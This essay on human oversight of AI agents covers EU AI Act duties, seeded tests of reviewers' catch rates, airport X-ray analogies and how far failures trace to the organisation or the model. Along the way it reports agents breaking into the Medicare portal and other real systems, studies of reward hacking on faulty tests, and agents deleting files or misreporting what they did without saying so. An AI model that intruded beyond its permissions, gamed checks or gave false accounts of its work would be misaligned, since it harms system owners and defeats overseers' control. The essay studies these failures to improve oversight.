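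People seem to notice when their role is token. In an experiment involving a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. If overseers of agents react the same way, an employer that denies them any real say can't count on a sense of responsibility to keep them careful.

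Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works. An agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Most of his evidence concerns predictive tools, such as those that estimate a defendant's risk before trial. But an agency that can't show its staff catch errors in a single score has even less reason to assume they would catch errors in an agent's long run of actions.

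Somebody still has to answer for what the agent does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) agree in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that checking an agent's every action defeats the purpose of using one. They propose that the person who deploys the agent do most of the oversight beforehand. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, some of them confidential. She decides in advance what the agent may do and what it must pass to her, then later inspects its records and revises the rules. If the agent leaks something, she owes the people affected an explanation even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

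This answers much of Elish's worry, because it makes the person with real control answerable. It works less well if a board has already decided to use an agent and tells a junior employee to write the agent's rules, because that employee then becomes the crumple zone. The proposal is philosophical, and nobody has tested it. Its support from other researchers is also narrower than it looks, because two of its four authors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, helped write both the paper by Sterz and colleagues and the framework by Gaube and colleagues.

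Managers might instead respond to a serious failure by requiring a senior engineer to sign off every change that an AI helped to make. The advantage is that the person who takes the blame can also change the system, but seniority doesn't give her more time. If she has two hours a day for 60 changes, she can spend two minutes on each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she can do only 12, so the company has to choose the riskiest fifth and check the rest another way. If it sends her all 60, junior staff may also review less carefully because they expect her to catch what they miss.

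### What EU law asks of providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, reject or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

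The European Commission's text of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule might have prevented the Detroit arrest. However, EU or national law can exempt the police where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

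Deployers' main duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

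Sterz and colleagues match competence and training to epistemic access, and authority to causal power, but they find little in the law that corresponds to fitting intentions. Article 26, for example, does not expressly stop a company from paying its overseers by the number of actions they approve.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as systems that affect access to jobs or education. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For systems that form part of regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

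High-risk systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that starts using a high-risk agent in November 2027 could avoid these duties for years. Agents change often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

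Deployers already have an AI literacy duty, which covers more than high-risk systems. From February 2025 they had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the amendments weakened this to taking measures that support such understanding.

*Regulating AI Agents* questions whether the Act will do much to regulate agents even when it fully applies. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, so an agent that prepares supplier payments may fall outside both articles. Where Article 26 applies, its oversight duty is general, and what deployers must monitor depends on the provider's instructions.

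According to the same paper, the usual emergency controls may not suit agents. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. Unforeseen triggers are less of a problem for the Act's stop button, because a person can press it for reasons nobody anticipated. But that person has to notice the problem while the agent is still working, and many of its actions take less than a second. Payments and emails are also harder to undo than changes to files with a backup.

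Vague duties have some merit. A fixed number of overseers per agent would suit few organisations, and Sterz and colleagues consider some flexibility useful because different settings need different amounts of power and knowledge. But they also warn that courts will have to decide what "effective" oversight means without much guidance. Lawmakers could keep the flexibility while requiring deployers to show that their overseers catch errors, much as Green proposes for government agencies.

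Canada's rules go further than Article 14, which requires only that people can step in. As Green describes them, federal agencies that use high-risk AI must involve people during the decision process and leave the final decision to a person. For an agent, this would mean a permission prompt for every important decision, and Anthropic's testers showed how easily people approve such prompts. The Canadian approach makes clear who made the decision, but it doesn't ensure that this person had the time or knowledge to make it well.

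Under some European and British data-protection guidance, a system's decisions count as fully automated if people agree with it too often. Users approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which looks bad by that standard, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions. Pressure to refuse more often could also backfire, since Green cites several studies in which people's overrides did more harm than good.

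### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get unpublished data from another government body and failed. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Studying the model could help explain why the agent did this, but explaining why the government didn't know for almost three months requires looking at the organisations involved.

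OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, having found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It sent an email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address for public reports of security problems.

Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, but nobody noticed the email until Friday afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email.

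In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept access. It offered to brief the agency's security teams. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

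The news reached the prime minister's office 92 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. The number of runs may explain why it took so long to find the incident, but not why it took another four weeks to send the email. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what the agent had done. A rule requiring the company to tell the owner of an affected system within 24 hours of recording an incident would have saved at least 28 days.

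The Australian side lost time as well. Services Australia runs a 24-hour security operations centre, and a call there could have started the investigation on the Thursday morning. OpenAI instead used a channel meant for tips from strangers, and the agency handled the message as that kind of tip.

Article 26 wouldn't have closed this gap, even if it had been in force and had covered Australia. After a serious incident, it requires a deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In this case OpenAI was both provider and deployer. The article doesn't require the deployer to inform the owner of an outside system that an agent has broken into, though the owner is often best placed to limit the damage.

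### Who may do what with one agent

The company with the payments agent can settle most of these questions before it switches the agent on. The table shows one untested way to divide the rights, and its time limits are assumptions.

| Right or duty | Who has it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | Any clerk on duty | Needs nobody's agreement, only a one-line note |
| Release a held payment | Finance manager on duty | Must first call the supplier on a number the company already had |
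| Pause the agent | Any clerk, the finance manager or the security lead | The agent stops at its next safe point and starts no new payments |
| Restart the agent | Security lead and risk officer together | Must first record the cause and what has changed |
| Grant a permission | Finance manager asks, security lead decides | Expires after 90 days unless someone renews it |
| Change which payments need review | Risk officer | Must first hear from the clerks |
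| Report an incident inside the company | Whoever finds it | Tells the finance manager, security lead and risk officer within an hour |
| Report an incident outside the company | Risk officer | Tells affected suppliers or system owners, and the agent's provider, within 24 hours, and the authorities when the law requires it |

Pausing an agent should be easy because a mistaken pause does little harm. In the earlier budget, 40 agents brought in $4 million a year, or about $11 an hour each, while one harmful action cost $10,000. Pausing the payments agent would also make some suppliers wait, but staff can send urgent payments by hand. Restarting should be harder because people will be keen to get the agent working again before they understand what went wrong.

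The finance manager can pause the agent but can't restart it or widen its permissions, because her targets depend on payments going out. The risk officer works outside the finance department for the same reason. This division of roles roughly follows the layers that Gaube and colleagues recommend. Clerks step in on individual payments as they happen, the security lead looks for patterns over weeks and changes the system, and the risk officer enforces the rules.

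In a small firm, one person may have to fill several of these roles. It matters most that the person who can restart the agent isn't the one who gains from its output. If the firm has nobody suitable, it could ask its outside accountant to approve restarts.

Each right also needs a named person, a deputy and a phone number that someone answers when the agent is running. The company should find the numbers for outside contacts in advance, starting with the bank's fraud team and the security teams of any systems the agent can reach.

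## How to test whether overseers catch errors

A company can give its clerks a hold button, enough time and protection from blame, and still not know what share of bad payments they would stop. It can't calculate that share from the existing figures it will usually turn to, such as how often the clerks approve what the agent proposes, because those figures leave out how many bad payments the clerks saw.

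### What approval and override rates leave out

The share of actions that a reviewer refuses depends on three things:

refusal rate = p × c + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the catch rate, and w is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. The company's log contains only the refusal rate, and many combinations of p, c and w produce the same refusal rate. The table gives invented examples, each with 1,000 actions.

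| Situation | Harmful actions | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agent, careful reviewer | 2 | 2 | 28 | 97% | 100% |
| Risky agent, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 20 | 97% | 10% |
| Another reviewer's first month | 50 | 40 | 0 | 96% | 80% |
| Six months later, better model | 25 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 80% |
| Six months later, same model | 50 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 40% |

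The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts could come from either of the first two situations. The same problem appears in the last three rows, where the reviewer's refusals fall by half either because the new model makes half as many mistakes or because she has begun to let mistakes through.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing reveals little about whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

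A better display can make overseers more confident in an agent's wrong answers without making them much better at catching errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how a web-browsing agent presents its work. The 12 people who tried the new design found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But a company that only surveyed these users would have heard mostly favourable answers and would not have learned how many errors they missed.

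### How a seeded test works

A seeded test avoids these problems because the company knows how many errors it planted. If it plants 20 errors and the clerks stop 9, they have caught 45%.

The company needs realistic errors for the test, and its own past incidents are the best source. If it has few, it could start from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts failures described in 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 categories. In a follow-up study, 73 users of agents rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. These ratings are impressions, not measured catch rates, but they suggest that a test of obvious errors would show little about whether overseers catch severe ones.

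The score also depends heavily on which errors are used. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed one defect 8% of the time and another 75%. A company can therefore raise or lower its score substantially by choosing different errors, so it should keep the mix the same when it compares months.

A test error must be harmless if the reviewer misses it, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. A payments company could put a fake payment in a clerk's queue and have its software block the payment even if the clerk approves it. As a second safeguard, the company could use one of its own bank accounts as the "fraudulent" account.

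Planting an erroneous payment directly in the clerk's queue tests only the clerk. Planting it among the agent's actions, before the monitor decides what to send her, also tests whether the monitor flags it.

For each test, the company should record whether the clerk stopped the payment, how long she took and what reason she gave. It should also count the good payments she stopped, since a clerk who stops every payment will catch every planted error.

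The clerk should hear the result soon afterwards. Participants in the coding study saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

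The company's response should depend on which errors were missed, by whom and when. If nearly every clerk misses a changed account number, the screen probably hides it. If one clerk misses errors that her colleagues catch, she may need practice, or a break if she misses them mostly late in her shift. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written by the EU's data protection supervisor for EU institutions, recommends that failures lead to a review of the system, "not scapegoating."

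### False bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener checking the images presses a button if she sees a threat, and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, she checks the image again with the fake removed, in case the bag also contains a real threat. The British contractor QinetiQ, which published *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, has supported the UK's regulated programme for over 20 years.

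Airports do this partly because real bombs and guns are extremely rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and decide sooner that nothing is there. Overseers of agents face a similar problem. In the company with 40 agents, only about one request in 470 is harmful.

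People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven remedies, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also caused more false alarms. The extra targets have to resemble the real ones. In an experiment that Chen and Howe cite, showing a water bottle in 44% of images didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. So a clerk who practises on misspelt supplier names may not get better at noticing a changed bank account.

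*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of whether the airport tests measure anything useful. They analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They also had results from about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fake threats, the odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher.

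So the fake images can show which screeners are better. But screeners scored higher on them than in the covert tests, so a company whose clerks catch 80% of planted errors should expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones. The study also had no group without the tests, so it can't show that they improve detection. Scores rose over the four years, but the airport may have replaced as few as 10% of its images each year, so screeners could have learned to recognise the old ones.

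Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, investigated why the fake threats are easier to detect. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle beside a laptop and belt that were lined up with the tray. These images raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Nearly empty bags had a much larger effect, and without them the detection rate was about 10 points lower. A company should therefore worry less about small flaws in a planted invoice than about making it too simple, and should hide some errors in long, untidy invoices.

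Chen and Howe found less benefit from planted targets. Their volunteers searched for a simulated tumour that appeared in 4% of images. The experiment compared having two people check each image, with a third settling disagreements, against having one person check each image after the experimenters had added enough planted tumours that 44% of all images contained one. The planted tumours led people to find more of the tumours that had not been planted, but also to raise more false alarms. The volunteers had become more willing to answer "yes" but were not clearly better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics.

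If a clerk holds fewer payments than her employer would like, flagging payments as suspicious more readily could be an improvement, even if more suppliers get paid late. Chen and Howe also cite two studies, one of baggage screeners and one of people who check cervical cancer tests, in which bursts of frequent targets did make people better at telling real targets from false ones.

### How many tests are enough

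The number of tests needed depends on how precisely the company wants to know the catch rate:

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / e²

Here c is the expected catch rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If the catch rate is near 50%, the company needs about 96 tests to estimate it to within 10 percentage points and about 385 to estimate it to within 5, because halving the margin takes four times as many tests. The company needs fewer tests if the rate is far from 50%. At 90%, for example, it needs about 138 for a 5-point margin.

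The company with 40 agents budgeted 200 hours a year for testing its reviewers with planted errors. If each test takes half an hour to prepare and follow up, that allows 400 tests, enough to estimate the whole team's catch rate to within 5 percentage points. Reviewers handle about 210,000 requests a year, so planted errors would be nearly as rare as real ones, which makes the result more realistic.

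The reviewers need to stop about 44% of harmful actions for the company to break even. If they catch 60% of the first 96 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and the company can be fairly confident that the deployment pays. If they catch 50%, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which includes the break-even rate, so the company needs to run more tests.

Judging one person takes many more tests than most companies can run. With 40 tests a year, each of the ten reviewers would have a score with a margin of error of about 15 points. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects skill rather than luck. In the first six months of their data, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has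 consequences for someone. Reaching 0.9 required 357 tests per screener in the first six months and 728 in the last six, when most screeners scored so well that it was hard to tell them apart.

A standard formula, which fitted the airport data well, predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old number. Going from 93 tests to 40 makes k about 0.43, so a reliability of 0.7 falls to about 0.5. If the company's reviewers differ from one another as much as the screeners did, about half the variation in their yearly scores will be due to luck.

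A small firm can still learn something from a few tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results to get a large enough sample, and a firm with two clerks could combine both clerks' results over a year. If they catch 3 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 5% and 36%. That range is wide, but all of it is too low for a company that needs 44%. If they miss all of the first ten, their true rate is unlikely to be above 26%.

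The firm could also collect 50 old payments, add ten errors and have the clerks review them all in one afternoon. Errors would be much more common than in real work, and the clerks would expect a test, so they should do better than usual. A bad score would therefore be a serious warning, but a good score would be only weak evidence that the clerks catch errors in their daily work.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but this doesn't show that anyone presses it at the right time. Proper experiments would show whether they do, but need research expertise and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running a test when a checklist leaves doubts.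 This makes sense for a regulator with thousands of companies to inspect, but a single company has the resources to plant a few errors even if it passes every item on the checklist.

### Other measures worth keeping

Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone thought to plant, so a company also needs to look at its reviewers' ordinary work.

Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing review time with the complexity of the agent's work. If a reviewer spends no longer on a 40-step task than on a 4-step one, she has probably stopped reading closely. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A very short review is good evidence that nobody read the work, but a reviewer may take a long time only because she was interrupted.

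Counting keystrokes would be a worse way to judge whether reviewers are catching errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed the defect went without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. The study also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed who would find the defect, so companies have little reason to monitor reviewers with cameras or wristbands.

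A second person can also re-examine past decisions, like the senior radiologist in an example from Gaube and colleagues. The EDPS checklist suggests a fixed sample, for instance 10% of all logged decisions, that includes different outcomes. At the company with 40 agents, this would mean checking about 21,000 decisions a year, or 700 hours of work at two minutes each. If reviewers stop 60% of harmful actions, the auditor would find at most about 18 that they missed. Concentrating on large payments and very quick approvals would be more efficient, with a small random sample to find problems elsewhere. Audits measure the catch rate slowly, but they can find kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

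Auditors should also compare the agent's summary with what it actually did. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked a web agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. For payments, software can do much of this comparison by checking that the number of payments, their recipients and the totals match the bank statement.

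Finally, the company can track whether someone dealt with each warning before its deadline, much as Kaiser Permanente tracks its nurses' responses and Penda Health tracked ignored warnings. The share of warnings dealt with on time, counting unanswered ones as failures, is more useful than the average reaction time the EDPS suggests measuring, because an average leaves out warnings that nobody answered.

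Researchers have tried only some of these measures with AI agents, and in experiments rather than ordinary workplaces.

| Measure | Use with AI agents so far |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Review time | Recorded in the coding experiment; only a proposal for workplaces |
| Audits of past decisions | Only a proposal |
| Agent's account against what happened | Checked by hand in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues; only a proposal as a routine audit |
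| Response before a deadline | Only a proposal; hospitals and clinics track responses to warnings |

### Surveillance, targets and tests that people recognise

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Airports already do this. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low on the fake images, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

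A company can reduce the intrusion by telling staff that it runs tests and what it records, showing individual results only to the reviewer and her coach, and reporting only team results to managers. Forty tests a year would be too few to rank people fairly anyway. The objection applies more strongly to timing every review, which collects far more data about each person and reveals less about whether she catches errors.

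Any of these measures can also stop being useful once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Clerks will hold too many good payments if their bonuses depend on catching planted errors, or leave payments open on screen if their bonuses depend on review time. Managers can inflate the catch rate by planting easy errors before an inspection. The risk officer, rather than the finance manager, should therefore choose the errors and report wrongly held payments alongside the catch rate.

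The extra work for reviewers is small. At two minutes each, 400 tests take about 13 hours a year across the whole team. Timing matters more, because a planted error could distract a clerk from a real one during a busy hour, or wake a finance manager at night. The EDPS recommends planting errors only when this won't harm reviewers' performance or affect the public.

Reviewers who learn to expect tests are a harder problem. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fake images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that its image contains no fake threat. Similarly, a clerk who puts a strange payment on hold and hears that it isn't a test may relax and release it. The company should make her finish the usual checks, including the call to the supplier, before telling her whether it was a test.

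Airports also run covert tests for this reason. A company could do the same by having an outsider email the agent a false change of bank details for a test supplier, then checking whether the agent, the monitor or the clerk stops the next payment.

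## How much of the failure comes from the model

Suppose the payments company runs these covert tests and finds that its clerks stop only 30% of the bad payments. It could reorganise the clerks' work or buy a different agent, but the test result doesn't show which would help more.

A poor model may attempt more harmful actions than a better one, which gives the clerks more to catch but doesn't make them worse at catching it. A model can also make its harmful actions harder to catch, for instance by reporting that it has confirmed a supplier's bank details when it hasn't. The company loses money in both cases, but only the false report makes the check itself fail.

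### What would settle the question

The clearest test would run the same agent under different oversight arrangements, and different agents under the same arrangement. The table shows invented results for two agents and two arrangements. Each figure is the number of harmful actions that nobody stops per 10,000 tasks.

| | Old arrangement (stops 20%) | New arrangement (stops 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent (attempts 50) | 40 | 20 |
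| New agent (attempts 10) | 8 | 4 |

Changing only the arrangement prevents 20 harmful actions, and changing only the agent prevents 32. Changing both prevents 36 rather than 52, because the two changes prevent some of the same actions. If the company already had the new agent, the new arrangement would prevent only 4 more. The percentage of the harm that is the organisation's fault therefore depends on how good the agent already is.

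Most workplace evidence isn't enough to fill in such a table. An organisation that upgrades usually changes both things at once and sees only the fall from 40 to 4. The Boston hospital, for example, lost years of alert tuning when it replaced its records system. Accident investigators have the opposite problem, because they study one machine in one organisation, so neither varies.

Experiments could separate the two causes, but they would have to be large. Testing three agents under three oversight arrangements requires nine groups, and estimating a catch rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 tests per group. If each tester meets only one dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment, the study needs about 3,500 testers, more than three times as many as Anthropic hired. Researchers usually compare models with no people involved instead, or study people who all oversee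 the same agent.

### The same models in different teams

The study closest to the full test has AI agents in every role. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty and would fail correct code. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

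When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% did. The model was the same, so the difference came from what the agents could see. Telling agents in the instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted also increased cheating. Of 68 agents given that sentence and shown no teammate's work, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence.

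Models also behaved differently in the same set-up. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for the related gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The same fix also worked better on one model than another. When a note told agents about the faulty test, the share that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44% for the older gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. A deployer that copies another company's fix can't assume it will work as well on a different model.

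In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode tried a simpler change on more models. It gave 22 models the same 23 security exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheats would fail, cut cheating from 33% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more than before. Some of those increases may be due to chance, because with 23 exercises per model, one extra cheat raises a model's rate by over four percentage points.

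In both experiments, the arrangement had a large effect on most models and hardly any on a few. Neither experiment had a human overseer, so they show how the arrangement affects what agents attempt but not whether people would catch it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that agents could pass only by cheating. Ordinary work may include fewer such incentives.

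### The case for blaming the organisation

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), about Penda's clinics in Nairobi, states that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor." Its main evidence is that clinicians ignored far fewer critical warnings once Penda began coaching them, although the underlying model stayed the same.

OpenAI sells that model and paid for the study, so it has an interest in attributing disappointing results to how customers use it. Penda had also repaired the software shortly before the coaching began, so coaching can't account for all of the improvement.

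The study's figures suggest that a better model could also reduce errors. Physicians found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool. By the end, clinicians left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits. Even if all of those visits contained a treatment error, they would account for only 20 of the 49 percentage points. In the other visits with errors, the tool had no red warning outstanding, so it had missed the problem, rated it as less serious, or applied a looser standard than the physicians. The share of errors without a red warning may have been smaller earlier in the coaching period, when more visits ended with one unresolved. Coaching clinicians to heed warnings can't fix errors that the tool didn't warn them about.

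The argument that the organisation is at fault, rather than the model, is stronger where the machine was right and harm followed anyway. The sensors on the helicopter G-WNSR, for example, had recorded the failing bearing the day before the accident. Kaiser Permanente's results also support the argument, because fewer patients died after it gave nurses time to act on a model's alerts, even though the model misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

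### The case for blaming the model

No staffing plan can make up for a model that misses too many problems. The best-known example is a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose records system many American hospitals use, supplied the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

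The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold Wong and colleagues chose, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Among 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged just 183 (7%) who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful.

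The alerts covered only a third of the cases, however well doctors responded to them. Better coaching or a named owner for the alert wouldn't have changed this. A lower threshold would have caught more cases, but the hospital was already flagging nearly one stay in five.

Hospitals were still partly responsible for the failure, because many had adopted the model without checking it on their own patients. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders as a clue. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures describe the version before this overhaul.

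Comparing Epic with Kaiser can't show whether Kaiser's nurses made the difference, because the two differed in their models as well as their arrangements. Kaiser's model was more accurate, scoring 0.82 on the same scale, and it predicted a different outcome.

For AI agents, the differences between models can be much larger. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

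Cheating rates ran from 0.8% to 62.8%. If the best agent cheats in a share b of its runs with nobody watching, and another cheats in a share r, overseers of the other agent must catch

1 − b/r

of its cheating to do as well. For the worst agent, that is 1 − 0.8/62.8, or about 98.7%.

| Agent | Share of runs with cheating | Catch rate needed to match the best agent unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | – |
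| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 98.7% |

No human check described so far comes close to 98.7%. Overseers who caught 60% of the worst agent's cheating, about the rate in Yan's experiment, would miss cheating in 25% of runs. Anthropic's classifier, at 89%, would miss it in about 7%. These rates come from different tasks, so they only illustrate the scale of the problem. Still, a company using one of the worst agents should probably replace the agent before reorganising anyone's work.

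A company that already uses one of the better agents has less to gain. The seven agents with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

How models rank also depends on which danger is measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which cheated more than OpenAI's, were among the best at resisting instructions that outsiders hide in the material an agent reads. A company whose agent handles suppliers' emails may care more about those attacks than about cheating.

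Overseers would probably catch a smaller share of cheating by an agent that seldom cheats, because people find rare targets harder to spot. That agent would still be the more sensible choice. If overseers caught only 13.6% of the best agent's cheating, undetected cheating would occur in 0.7% of runs.

Organisations also choose which agent to use. A finance director who buys the cheapest one without checking its record is partly to blame when it cheats.

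### Failures with several causes

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the tests and told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with one of its testing partners.

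The mistaken connection let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why they carried on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

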